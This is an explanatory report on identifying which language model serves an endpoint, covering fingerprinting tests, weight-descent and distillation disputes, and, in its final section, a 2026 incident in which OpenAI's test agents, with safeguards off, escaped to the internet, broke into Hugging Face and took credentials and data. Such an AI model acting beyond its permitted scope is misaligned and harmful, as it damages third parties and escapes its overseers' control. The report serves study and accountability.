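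Two newer methods test behaviour that a system prompt is less likely to change. AgentProv, from Wang and colleagues' paper, offers the model several tools that would do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one it picks. Models have stable preferences among such tools, apparently from training. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests models on obscure numerical facts at the edge of their knowledge. Every capable model gets the easy facts right, and a model's answers on very obscure ones vary between attempts. On some facts in between, a model gives the same answer each time, often a wrong one, while other models answer differently.

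The table shows how many times each method raised a false alarm about an unchanged model. The first two columns come from trials by Fang and colleagues, and the third comes from trials by Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Ordinary conditions | Varied prompts and settings | Added system prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 3 of 15 |
| Model Equality Testing | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 10 of 15 |
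| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | not tested |
| AgentProv | not tested | not tested | 1 of 15 |

Each team compared its own method with older ones that it had to adapt to the task, and the older methods might do better if their designers adapted them. The trials are also small. KBF raised no false alarms in a further 28 trials under ordinary conditions, but even 44 trials without a false alarm are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. KBF also caught all 155 swaps to a model in the same price class or a cheaper one, which are the swaps that would make commercial sense for a seller.

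In the shadow API audit, 11 of 24 endpoints failed LLMmap, and how strongly this suggests substitution depends on the test's false-alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues found a rate of 3% on six endpoints that they had set up themselves. At that rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about 0.7 failures, and 11 would be overwhelming evidence of substitution. At the rate of 5 in 16 that Fang and colleagues found, they would produce about 7.5, and 11 would be only a little more than expected. Zhang and colleagues also ran Model Equality Testing on mathematics and science questions. It rejected all 11 failed endpoints on at least one of the two sets, but it also rejected six of the 13 that had passed LLMmap. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because a hidden system prompt can mislead both. The audit is good evidence that shadow APIs often don't deliver what the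 official endpoint does, but much weaker evidence of how often they swap the model.

Fang and colleagues' own survey of resellers probably answers that question more accurately. KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms, two of them only narrowly. Six of the seven were advertised as Anthropic's Claude models, and none of the six GPT-5.4 endpoints failed. Within a platform, a low price was a useful warning. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the cheaper version failed on five of them, while the more expensive one failed on only one. Zhang and colleagues had found that a service's price relative to the official one did not predict how much accuracy fell, but they had only 24 endpoints from three sellers. Even a KBF flag means only that the answers were inconsistent with the reference, and Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would take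 further evidence.

An endpoint that behaves unusually may still be running the advertised model. In Parikh's October audit of OpenRouter, 22 of 96 endpoints gave answers that differed significantly from those of other hosts of the same model. Of those 22, 18 still resembled the advertised model more than any of the other 93 models on record, and they probably differed in settings such as reasoning.

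### Picking one model out of many

Comparing a seller's model with a trusted copy of the advertised model can only show whether the two match. If they don't, or if the seller never named a model, identifying the seller's model requires a list of candidates and a record of how each one behaves.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, July 2026) built such a record from the shortest possible answers. The study gave 165 models ten small tasks, such as flipping a coin or naming a random number between 1 and 100, a favourite colour or a random city, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Most models answered each of the 40 combinations of task and language 30 times, with reasoning switched off. Collecting the answers cost $34. The method works because language models are bad at being random. Asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5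 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

Bruckner measures the gap between two models with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no answer in common. If p and q are the two models' probabilities for an answer and m is the average of p and q, then

divergence = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

where each sum runs over all possible answers. In the earlier example, with 42 and 37 at 80% and 20% for one model and 50% each for the other, the divergence is about 0.07. That sounds like a real difference, but when Bruckner split one model's answers to a single task into two halves, the median divergence between the halves was 0.075. A gap of that size on one question is ordinary noise, and the method depends on averaging over many.

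Averaged over the 40 combinations, two halves of the same model's answers were typically 0.14 apart and two different models 0.46. To turn this into a test, the tester has to choose a cut-off, and a stricter one rejects more honest endpoints but accepts fewer false ones. At the cut-off where the two error rates are equal, both were 7.3%, or 10.6% with only eight combinations. The test is weaker when the trusted copy runs at a different host from the suspect, which is the usual situation for a customer. The same model at two hosts was typically 0.23 apart. A randomly chosen genuine pair was closer together than a randomly chosen false pair 97% of the time under the original conditions, but only 88% across hosts.

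The study found several anomalies. Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B, which Parikh later found to answer alike, were 0.141 apart, as close as two halves of one model's data usually are. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to run the same model and counted ten as anomalous. The paper describes these ten as further apart than two distinct models typically are, but its cut-off only required them to be further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The most extreme pair, two hosts of Llama 3.2 3B, was 0.716 apart, which is hard to explain by settings alone. At the low end, GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI itself were 0.392 apart, which is less than the typical gap between different models and may well have an innocent explanation.

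Parikh's *Forty Questions* is similar in spirit but scores the answers differently. For each candidate, it estimates how probable the observed answers would have been, and it picks the candidate with the highest total. The estimate for one answer is

(times the candidate gave this answer + 0.1) ÷ (number of the candidate's recorded answers + 0.1 × V)

where V is the number of different answers that all the models together have given to the question, plus one. Suppose V is 20 and an endpoint names "petrichor" as a smell. A candidate that said "petrichor" in six of its eight recorded answers gets 6.1 ÷ 10 = 0.61, and one that never said it gets 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01. A single unusual word has made the first candidate 61 times as likely as the second. The added 0.1 keeps a candidate in the running if it happens never to have given an answer before.

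Parikh's scoring makes better use of a small number of answers. With one answer to each of 40 questions, it found the right model 92% of the time, while choosing the model with the smallest Jensen–Shannon divergence found it 65% of the time on the same data. The comparison puts Jensen–Shannon divergence at a disadvantage, because one answer per question is too little to estimate a distribution, and Bruckner used the measure with 15 or more. Hidden prompts hurt Parikh's method too, though less than they hurt Model Equality Testing. "You are a helpful assistant." lowered the accuracy of Parikh's method by 6 to 9 percentage points, and a made-up persona called Ava lowered it by 9 to 16.

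In the OpenRouter audit, 92 of the 96 endpoints matched the advertised model. Apart from the Maverick and Kimi K2.5 endpoints, two remained unexplained, the one at Mistral and one selling DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek endpoint was closest to Qwen 3.8 27B in the first run and to Grok 4.5 in the next two. A match that changes from day to day is weak evidence of which model is being served, and Parikh did not name one.

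### Why token counts failed on new cases

Using token counts takes even less work, because the tester does not have to interpret any answers. But Chen's August 2026 test did far worse on new pairs of endpoints than on the pairs used to develop it.

Chen sent 30 texts to both endpoints in a pair, calculated the difference in billed token count for each text, and found the most common difference. The pair's score was the share of texts with that difference, averaged over three rounds. The score should be 1 if the endpoints share a tokenizer and any hidden prompt is fixed. In the 12 pairs Chen used to develop the test, models of the same family scored at least 0.79 and unrelated models scored at most 0.53. Chen set the threshold between these scores, at 0.725, and did not change it afterward.

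Six of the 12 new pairs could not be compared because the account hit rate limits on some models, two Gemini models omitted token counts from their replies, and the account's data policy blocked one pair. One of the six was GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, whose matching token counts had helped to identify Ox Alpha days earlier.

The test recognised two of the four remaining same-family pairs, a *sensitivity* of 50%, though with so few pairs the true figure could be from about 15% to 85%. It correctly rejected both unrelated pairs. Changing the threshold would not have made the test reliable, because two versions of DeepSeek V4 scored 0.43, lower than some unrelated pairs had scored during development.

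This happened because Chen calibrated the test on one relationship between models and then used it to detect a broader one. During development, all the models with the same family name happened to split and wrap text in nearly the same way. Some of the new pairs did not, perhaps because the developer had changed the tokenizer or the hidden text around a request between versions. A match on many varied texts is therefore useful evidence of a connection, but a mismatch does not rule one out.

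### How likely a match is to be right

An accurate test can still produce mostly wrong matches if the list of candidates is long. Suppose an investigator has 40 equally likely candidates, one of which is the right model. The test recognises the right model 95% of the time and wrongly accepts any other model 5% of the time. On average, the right model produces 0.95 matches and the 39 wrong ones produce 39 × 0.05 = 1.95. The chance that a given match is correct is

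0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 1.95) ≈ 33%

So two matches out of three are wrong, although the test sounds 95% reliable. Bruckner's method has the same problem if someone uses it to search the whole list. With an error rate of 7.3%, it would accept about 12 of the 164 wrong models along with the right one.

Reducing false positives makes a match more likely to be correct. If the test wrongly accepted only 0.5% of other models, the chance that a match was correct would rise to 83%. Alternatively, adding a second test with the original error rates would raise that chance to 90% for a candidate that passed both, if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. Two tests based on wording do not meet that condition, because one hidden prompt can disturb both. A wording test and a token-count test, as in the Maverick case, come closer because they depend on different parts of the system.

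The chance that a seller who fails a test is cheating depends as much on how common cheating is as on the test's accuracy. Suppose 4% of 1,000 endpoints run a substitute, roughly the share that failed to match in Parikh's audit. A test that catches 95% of substitutes and wrongly flags 5% of honest endpoints would flag 38 of the 40 substitutes and 48 of the 960 honest endpoints, so most of the flagged endpoints would be honest. If 40% ran a substitute, as might be true in a bad part of the shadow market, the test would flag 380 substitutes and 30 honest endpoints, and 93% of the flags would be correct. A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate a reputable platform further, but a fairly good reason to leave an anonymous reseller.

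### A model on no list

These calculations assume that the right model is among the candidates. If a government has trained a model in secret and never offered it to the public, outsiders have no record of how it answers. Testing 40 known models against it would produce two false matches on average, with an 87% chance of at least one if the errors were independent. The results would not show that these matches were false.

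An investigator will rarely be sure whether the model is on the list. If there is a 50% chance that it is, the probability that a given match is correct falls from 33% to 19%. Parikh's method always picks the best candidate, so its 92.5% accuracy would drop to about 46%, because half of the time the right answer would not be on the list. The method would need a rule for answering "none of these", and Parikh has not tested one. He cites another method, FLIPS, whose designers report 96% accuracy with every model on the list and 90% when some are missing, but they too were testing public models.

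In Bruckner's data, when a model was missing from the list, the closest match belonged to the wrong family at least a third of the time. The study removed each model in turn and looked at which of the others came closest. The closest model came from the same family in 59.5% of cases, against 18.4% by chance. The figure is about 66% without the 17 models from assorted small companies that Bruckner grouped as "other". Further training can cause these mismatches. Nvidia built one of its Nemotron models from Llama 3.3, but that model's answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to any Llama. If a state trained its own model from scratch, the method would still assign it to a family on the list, even though none would be correct.

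Testers also need a trusted copy of the claimed model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not apply when no one can obtain such a reference, and the same is true of Model Equality Testing and KBF. Inspecting the weights, or recomputing a sample of the answers on trusted machines, would be more reliable, but outsiders lack the access to do either. An operator who expects testing can also weaken all of these methods.

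Black-box tests can still help with a secret model in two ways. First, an investigator can compare its outputs with those of each known model and, if they differ greatly from all of them, conclude that it is probably new or heavily altered. The threshold for a large difference has to allow for hidden prompts and unusual settings, or an ordinary model with a long system prompt will look like a secret one. Second, the investigator can compare the unknown model with itself at different times. Gao and colleagues designed their test partly to detect whether an endpoint had changed since an earlier date, which does not require knowing the model's name. Someone who reached the same unknown system in March and again in June could check whether its answers had measurably changed and, if they had not, conclude that it was probably the same model. But the investigator would have to use the same prompts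 both times, which is impossible if the only record of the first encounter is text the model produced for someone else.

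## Models built from other models: Pangu, Qwen and the distillation accusations

A developer can build on someone else's model by modifying its weights or by training its own model on the other model's answers, which is called distillation. Anyone can look for traces of copied weights in the new model's file if its weights are public, but the clearest traces of distillation are in the account records of the company that supplied the answers, which outsiders normally can't see.

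### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released three open-source AI products, including a language model called Pangu Pro MoE, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design that divides part of each layer into many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. The claim mattered politically because US export controls had cut Huawei off from Nvidia's best processors.

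On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub disputing the claim. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had made Pangu Pro MoE by *upcycling* Qwen-2.5 14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Upcycling means copying a model's weights into a larger mixture-of-experts model and continuing the training. Alibaba's licence allows this if the developer gives credit, so the serious part of the accusation was that Huawei had misdescribed its model's origin.

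The group's test uses the attention matrices, four large tables of weights in each layer that control how the model relates tokens to one another. For each table, the test calculates the standard deviation, which measures how widely the numbers are spread. Following one type of table through all the layers gives a curve. The test rescales each curve to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compares it with the same curve in another model:

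correlation = average over all layers of (rescaled value in model A × rescaled value in model B)

Two curves of identical shape score 1, and two with nothing in common score about 0. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B scored 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973 on the four types of table, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models compared scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Curves also matched closely for models with a documented common origin, including Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba upcycled from a smaller model of its own.

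Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July. It said it had not made the model by further training another manufacturer's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The lab acknowledged using open-source code, which it called common practice, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei's AI Lab Fends Off Accusations It Copied Rival Models* (2025).

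That reply also addressed a second piece of evidence. Huawei's published code contained the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the Chinese technology site TMTPost. The line suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's software. But the software that runs a model is separate from its weights, and open-source licences usually require users to keep such notices, so a developer legitimately reusing the code would have kept the line too.

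The accuser, whose identity was hard to verify, claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder found a copy on the Wayback Machine. The South China Morning Post's *Huawei defends AI models as home-grown after whistle-blowers raise red flags* discloses that Alibaba owns the newspaper. Anyone can still repeat the calculation, because both models' weights are public.

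### Why a correlation of 0.927 does not settle the matter

The Pangu team objected on technical grounds that unrelated models also score high. In a reply on GitHub, it reported scores of 0.84 to 0.87 from using the same method to compare Baichuan2-13B, a model from another Chinese company, with two Qwen models and with Pangu itself. The team had an obvious interest in finding such pairs, but Yoon and colleagues' own results also support the objection. They found correlations of up to 0.9 within the Qwen family, which they attributed to shared infrastructure and methods. If those models did not inherit one another's weights, 0.927 is only slightly above what independently trained models can reach.

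High scores are easy to get because the curves can share a simple trend. Suppose the spread of the weights in four successive layers is 1, 2, 3 and 4 in one model and 1, 3, 4 and 6 in another. The correlation is 0.99, although the models have only one thing in common, that the spread grows with depth. Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar values, so a curve with dozens of points provides much less evidence than dozens of independent values would.

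A convincing test therefore needs unrelated models that otherwise resemble the accused pair, for example in size, number of layers and training data. Yoon and colleagues tested models known to be related, which shows that the method can recognise descent, but only unrelated pairs can show how often it wrongly detects descent. For the feed-forward matrices, the other main component of each layer, they present only one comparison pair, two Qwen models whose curves differed. They also set no cut-off before examining Pangu, which makes it harder to judge how surprising the score is.

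Some similarity can come from the measuring method itself. Tang and colleagues applied a common measure of similarity between models' internal activity to two unrelated sets of random numbers. With 200 samples of 8,192 numbers each, a realistic size for such tests, the score was 0.976 out of 1. A corrected formula reduced it to 0.001. Under the corrected formula, the seven unrelated models in their study still averaged 0.69, compared with 0.46 when their weights were random, so architecture explained part of the resemblance and training added more. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B was more similar to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than to its own further-trained version (0.674).

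Yoon and colleagues' method has since performed much better than the Pangu team's objection would suggest. In *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, Zhang and Goldstein (2025) report that it found 99.2% of related pairs on LeaFBench, a public benchmark of model descent, while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. They also point out that the benchmark lacks some combinations of models, including pruned and enlarged ones, and the Pangu accusation concerns an enlarged model. HonestAGI's evidence makes reuse of Qwen's weights a reasonable suspicion but does not establish it.

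### Comparing the weights directly

Zhang and Goldstein's own test, MDIR, checks whether two models arrange information in the same way in their token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model stores, one for each token in its vocabulary. Separately trained models should almost never share an arrangement. Training starts from random numbers, and the positions in the list have no fixed meaning, so separate training runs arrange similar information along unrelated directions. A model that inherits another's weights normally keeps the other model's arrangement.

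MDIR takes the tokens that both models have and finds the rotation that best lines up one set of embeddings with the other. It then finds the reordering of positions closest to that rotation, because someone hiding a copy might have shuffled them. The agreement between the rotation and the reordering gives a number c, called the trace, which can be as large as the number of positions, n. The probability that unrelated models would agree this well is approximately at most

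p = n! × e^(−c²/2)

The factor n! is the number of possible reorderings. It compensates for the fact that the test picks the best of them all.

Zhang and Goldstein ran an experiment that is particularly relevant to Pangu, whose tokenizer differs from Qwen's. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 positions, discarded its embeddings and continued training it with another company's tokenizer. After 1.64 billion tokens, c was 94.5 and the test found nothing, since the formula gives a value above 1 until c reaches about 102. After 12.05 billion tokens, c had risen to 325.9 and p was 10^−20,806. The new embeddings had recovered the old arrangement because they had adapted to the inherited weights in the rest of the model.

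A probability that small rules out coincidence if the test's assumptions hold, but it doesn't account for the chance that they fail or that an investigator loaded the wrong file. The controls are better evidence. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two sets of random starting numbers and two bodies of text. Models matched only when they had the same starting numbers, whether or not they had learned from the same text. MDIR therefore detects a shared origin in the weights, which is the evidence an accusation like HonestAGI's requires. In principle, it would also flag two models that started from the same random numbers, even if neither developer copied the other.

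MDIR classified every pair on LeaFBench correctly, and any cut-off for p between 0.001 and 10^−125,105 gave the same results. In another trial, with 25 models, it found all the known relationships, including those involving upcycled and pruned models. It found no link between DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were developed separately. MDIR can sometimes reconstruct how a developer built the new model. For SOLAR-10.7B, it correctly found that the developer had stacked the last 24 layers of Mistral-7B on top of that model's first 24. Zhang and Goldstein list one of the 25 models, Pangu Pro MoE, as being of unclear origin but do not discuss its result.

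Adding random noise to a model damages its performance before it hides the model's descent from this test. When Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the embeddings to Llama-3.2-3B, its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 54% to 26%, about what guessing would give, while the trace kept 99% of its maximum. They accept that some deliberate transformations of the weights might still escape detection. The test also can't determine whether one of two matching models came from the other, and if so which came first, or whether both came from a third. A buyer or regulator would need release dates and development records to tell.

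### Judging descent from answers alone

Investigators of a closed model have only its answers to work with, and the best published results from answers are weaker. Stemma, Zhang, Safronov and Martin's method for comparing models' choices on multiple-choice questions, selects 40 questions in three steps. It first finds questions where the original model gives the same wrong answer even when the options are reordered. It then discards those where the model barely preferred that answer, because a little further training could change it. Finally, it favours questions where an unrelated model, Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, rarely makes the same mistake.

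In a trial on 56 public models from seven lineages, Stemma detected 87.8% of the 98 related pairs and wrongly flagged 1% of the 672 unrelated pairs. Operators' settings made little difference. In a separate trial with added system prompts, role-play instructions and other changes, it detected 93.5% of related pairs at the same false-positive rate.

| Test | What it examines | Benchmark | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
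|---|---|---|---|
| MDIR | Weights | LeaFBench | 100% |
| Yoon and colleagues' test | Weights | LeaFBench | 99.2% |
| REEF | Internal activity | LeaFBench | 63.4% |
| Stemma | Answers | Stemma's 770 pairs | 87.8% |
| LLMmap | Answers | Stemma's 770 pairs | 10.2% |
| LLMPrint | Answers | Stemma's 770 pairs | 7.1% |

The last row shows how much a result can depend on the benchmark. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) presents LLMPrint, which searches for odd strings of text that make the original model slightly more likely to output one random token than another. It then checks whether the strings have the same effect on the suspect model. In the paper's own trial, with five original models and about 700 altered copies, LLMPrint found most of the copies with almost no false positives, but on Stemma's benchmark its results were close to guessing.

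The difference probably has much to do with how the testers sent their questions. Zhang, Safronov and Martin sent plain text to the original pretrained models but used a chat format for most of the suspects, as a real service would. When they used plain text throughout, the chance that another older method scored a related pair above an unrelated one rose from 56% to 99%. That was slightly better than Stemma's 97%, though Stemma still found more related pairs at 1% false positives. An accuser who cites a method's published accuracy should therefore check that the method was tested under conditions similar to the disputed case.

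Stemma's figures have limits. The 672 unrelated pairs come from only 21 combinations of lineages, so they amount to far fewer than 672 independent checks. The largest model had 14 billion weights, far smaller than leading systems. The questions came from a public collection, so a developer who expected the test could train its model to answer them differently. Stemma also needs the original model's token probabilities, so an outsider who suspected that a model came from Claude would need Anthropic's help to run the test. A match among many candidate models is weaker evidence than a match with a single suspect, for the same reason as in tests of resellers.

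### Training on another model's answers

None of these tests was designed to detect distillation, because a distilled model's weights still descend from whatever the distiller started from. Stemma's benchmark, for example, includes a Mistral model trained on the output of a DeepSeek model and counts it as a relative of Mistral.

The most detailed accusation came from Anthropic in February 2026. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the company said three Chinese developers used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from using its models to train competing ones.

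Anthropic drew its evidence from its own account records, citing internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and timing patterns. It said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. It also said that it had used metadata to trace requests to particular researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata had matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The content of the requests was further evidence, since some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step, which is useful material for training a reasoning model.

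Records like these can be strong evidence of who sent the requests, but Anthropic did not publish them, so outsiders have to trust its reading of them. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused and used the case to argue for restrictions on chip exports. It said that some requests came through proxy services that resell access, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. An account at such a service does not identify who sent each request.

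The records are weaker evidence of what happened to the answers. Anthropic had some indirect evidence about MiniMax, which it said redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. That fits systematic collection better than casual use. But only the accused company's training data would directly prove that the answers went into a particular model.

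The number of exchanges does not show how much a model gained from them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a negligible addition to the 14.8 trillion tokens on which it first trained V3. But DeepSeek has said it used about 800,000 examples in a later stage of making its R1 model, and 150,000 well-chosen answers could make a real difference there.

OpenAI has made similar claims with fewer details. In January 2025 it said it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, including through third-party routing services. The same committee had concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used unlawful distillation. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that foreign entities,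 mainly in China, were distilling American models on an industrial scale through tens of thousands of proxy accounts. The government may have had its own intelligence, but his statement could also rest partly on the companies' reports, so it is hard to treat as independent confirmation.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately answer reporters' questions about Anthropic's accusation. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's allegations baseless. DeepSeek had said in September 2025, in material published with a paper on R1 in *Nature*, that V3's training data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 might have learned from them indirectly. It denied deliberately including synthetic data in the final phase of V3's initial training.

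Many people in the field also object that distillation is common practice. Anthropic itself calls it a legitimate technique that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. Researchers also distill other companies' models. In 2023 a Stanford team built Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated with an OpenAI model. Critics add that American developers trained on other people's writing without asking. These objections bear on whether distillation is wrong more than on whether the three companies did it. But common use of distillation does make identification harder, because if many developers train on the outputs of the same few models, a resemblance to Claude or ChatGPT does little to identify a model's developer.

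A developer that wants proof from the finished model would have to prepare in advance. Sander and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, had a model write text with a watermark, a hidden statistical preference for certain words, then trained a second model partly on that text. They could detect the watermark's effect on the second model with high confidence even when only 5% of its training text was watermarked. Unlike account records, this method could provide evidence that a model's answers were used to train another model, although rewriting the answers first could weaken the watermark.

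### Why models name the wrong maker

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT. In one widely shared test it did so in five of eight attempts and called itself DeepSeek-V3 in the other three. Many people took this as proof that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's model.

A model's claim to be ChatGPT is poor proof of its origin, because the claim can arise in at least three ways. By late 2024 the web contained a lot of text in which an assistant calls itself ChatGPT, and a model trained on such pages may give the same name when asked. Deliberate distillation can have the same effect if the developer doesn't remove the teacher's name from the answers. An operator can also put a name in the system prompt. DeepSeek's statement in *Nature* fits the first explanation, and OpenAI's claims fit the second. The answer "ChatGPT" is about equally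 likely under either, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

The system prompt can lead a model to identify itself correctly as well as incorrectly. If the user of a further-trained Qwen2.5 model supplies no system prompt, the standard chat format adds one that begins "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud." A correct answer may therefore come from this prompt and reveal nothing about what the weights contain. A different model run with the same chat format would receive the same prompt.

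Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* that seven of the 27 models they examined showed confusion about their identity, a share close to the 11 of 41 in the *Just Ask* study. After comparing the models' outputs, they concluded that the confusion came from hallucination and found no sign that one model had copied another.

A model's statement about who developed it is some evidence of its origin, but the strength of that evidence depends on the name it gives. Suppose that OpenAI's models name OpenAI 95% of the time and other developers' models do so 20% of the time. The answer "OpenAI" is then weak evidence, because it is only about five times as likely from an OpenAI model as from another. If GLM models name Z.ai 70% of the time and other models do so 0.5% of the time, the answer "Z.ai" is 140 times as likely from a GLM model. These rates are invented,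 and real ones vary with the wording and language of the question. Both calculations also assume that nobody has instructed the model to give a particular name. An investigator who can't see the system prompt should use the name only to decide which models to compare first, and not as evidence for the final identification.

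## The Hugging Face intrusion: five days without knowing whose agents attacked

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, announced that an intruder had broken into some of its internal systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intruder as an autonomous system of *agents*, models connected to software that lets them run commands and act on the results. The company did not know which model powered them, "whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". A jailbroken model is one that somebody has tricked into ignoring its safety rules.

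On 21 July OpenAI said that the agents were its own. They ran on two models, the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards switched off. Neither of Hugging Face's hypotheses fits this account, because nobody had jailbroken the models and neither model was open-weight. Both hypotheses assumed that an outsider was using a publicly available model, but OpenAI had developed the models and was running the agents itself.

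The dates below come from Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length, and from OpenAI's August technical report.

| July 2026 (UTC) | At Hugging Face | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | | Agents in a test reach the public internet |
| 9 | First of the attacker's actions that Hugging Face later recovers | |
| 11 | Agents get the first secrets out of its live systems | |
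| 13 | Last recovered action | |
| 16 | Announces the intrusion, model unknown | |
| 17 | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | | Receives an alert about its internal systems and traces it to a test |
| 20 | Tells OpenAI that their findings overlap | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch |
| 21 | | Names its models in public |

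Press reports disagree about how long the attacker stayed unidentified, mainly because they measure from different starting points. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* (Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal) gives roughly ten days from the intrusion. *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* (Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters) gives about a week. The public waited five days, the time between the two announcements.

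### What the victim could work out

Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims get. The agents had worked from a machine they took over at another company, and Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the attack. The logs contained more than 17,000 events, which Hugging Face could match with its own platform's records. It used AI to sort them in hours instead of days. The first models it tried, which Tom's Hardware identifies as Anthropic's Fable 5 and an earlier Opus model, refused because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines.

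The number of actions, and the many short-lived computing environments they came from, indicated that software was carrying out the attack. Hugging Face also guessed that the attacker's *harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools, came from security research. This was close to the truth, since OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The disclosure gives no reason for the guess, but the recovered logs included answers submitted to an evaluation, which would have been a strong hint.

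The agents' choice of data was another clue. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Journal that the intruder browsed cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for anything a human attacker could sell. The only customer content it opened was five datasets whose names suggested a link to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a related test. An investigator could infer that the agents were taking such a test and looking for help with it. Many organisations could have been running one, but few had a model this capable without safeguards, so the list of suspects would have been short. Hugging Face published this explanation on 27 July, after OpenAI had come forward, and it is unclear how much of it Hugging Face had worked out by 16 July.

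Clément Delangue, the chief executive, suspected a frontier lab, one of the few companies that develop the most advanced models, because the agent was so sophisticated. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Its AI Models Were Behind Autonomous Cyberattack On Hugging Face* (2026) reports that he said so before OpenAI came forward, though the 16 July disclosure does not mention it. He was right, but sophistication is better evidence of who developed a model than of who is running it. An attack by a criminal who had jailbroken a frontier lab's model through an ordinary account might have looked much the same. Open-weight models were also good enough by then that Hugging Face relied on one for its own investigation.

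Hugging Face could not identify the model from its logs. Fingerprinting tests put chosen questions to a model, but Hugging Face had only text that the agents had written for their own purposes. The token counts that helped to identify Ox Alpha come from users' bills, and the only user here was OpenAI. Hugging Face could have compared the agents' commands with those of known models, but the research model was not among them. GPT-5.6 Sol was available to customers, but with safeguards that would probably have blocked the same work. At best, the comparison could have pointed to a relative of the research model.

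The logs also did not show how many agents there were. Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July describes a single agent from a single test run, as noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026* points out. A month later, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, reported many more. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to one agent. A few others also got in, and many more contributed through a message board inside OpenAI that Hugging Face could not see.

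A victim's logs can also understate the damage. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no bulk extraction in the logs reviewed does not prove that no data was taken. In its first announcement, Hugging Face mentioned internal datasets and credentials, and said that its assessment was still under way. OpenAI later reported that its agents had also downloaded four private code repositories.

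### How OpenAI found out

The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, and staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym. They still saw no link with Hugging Face. Staff then found credentials for Hugging Face's systems among files the agents had stored in an account at a third company. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with the intrusion it had announced.

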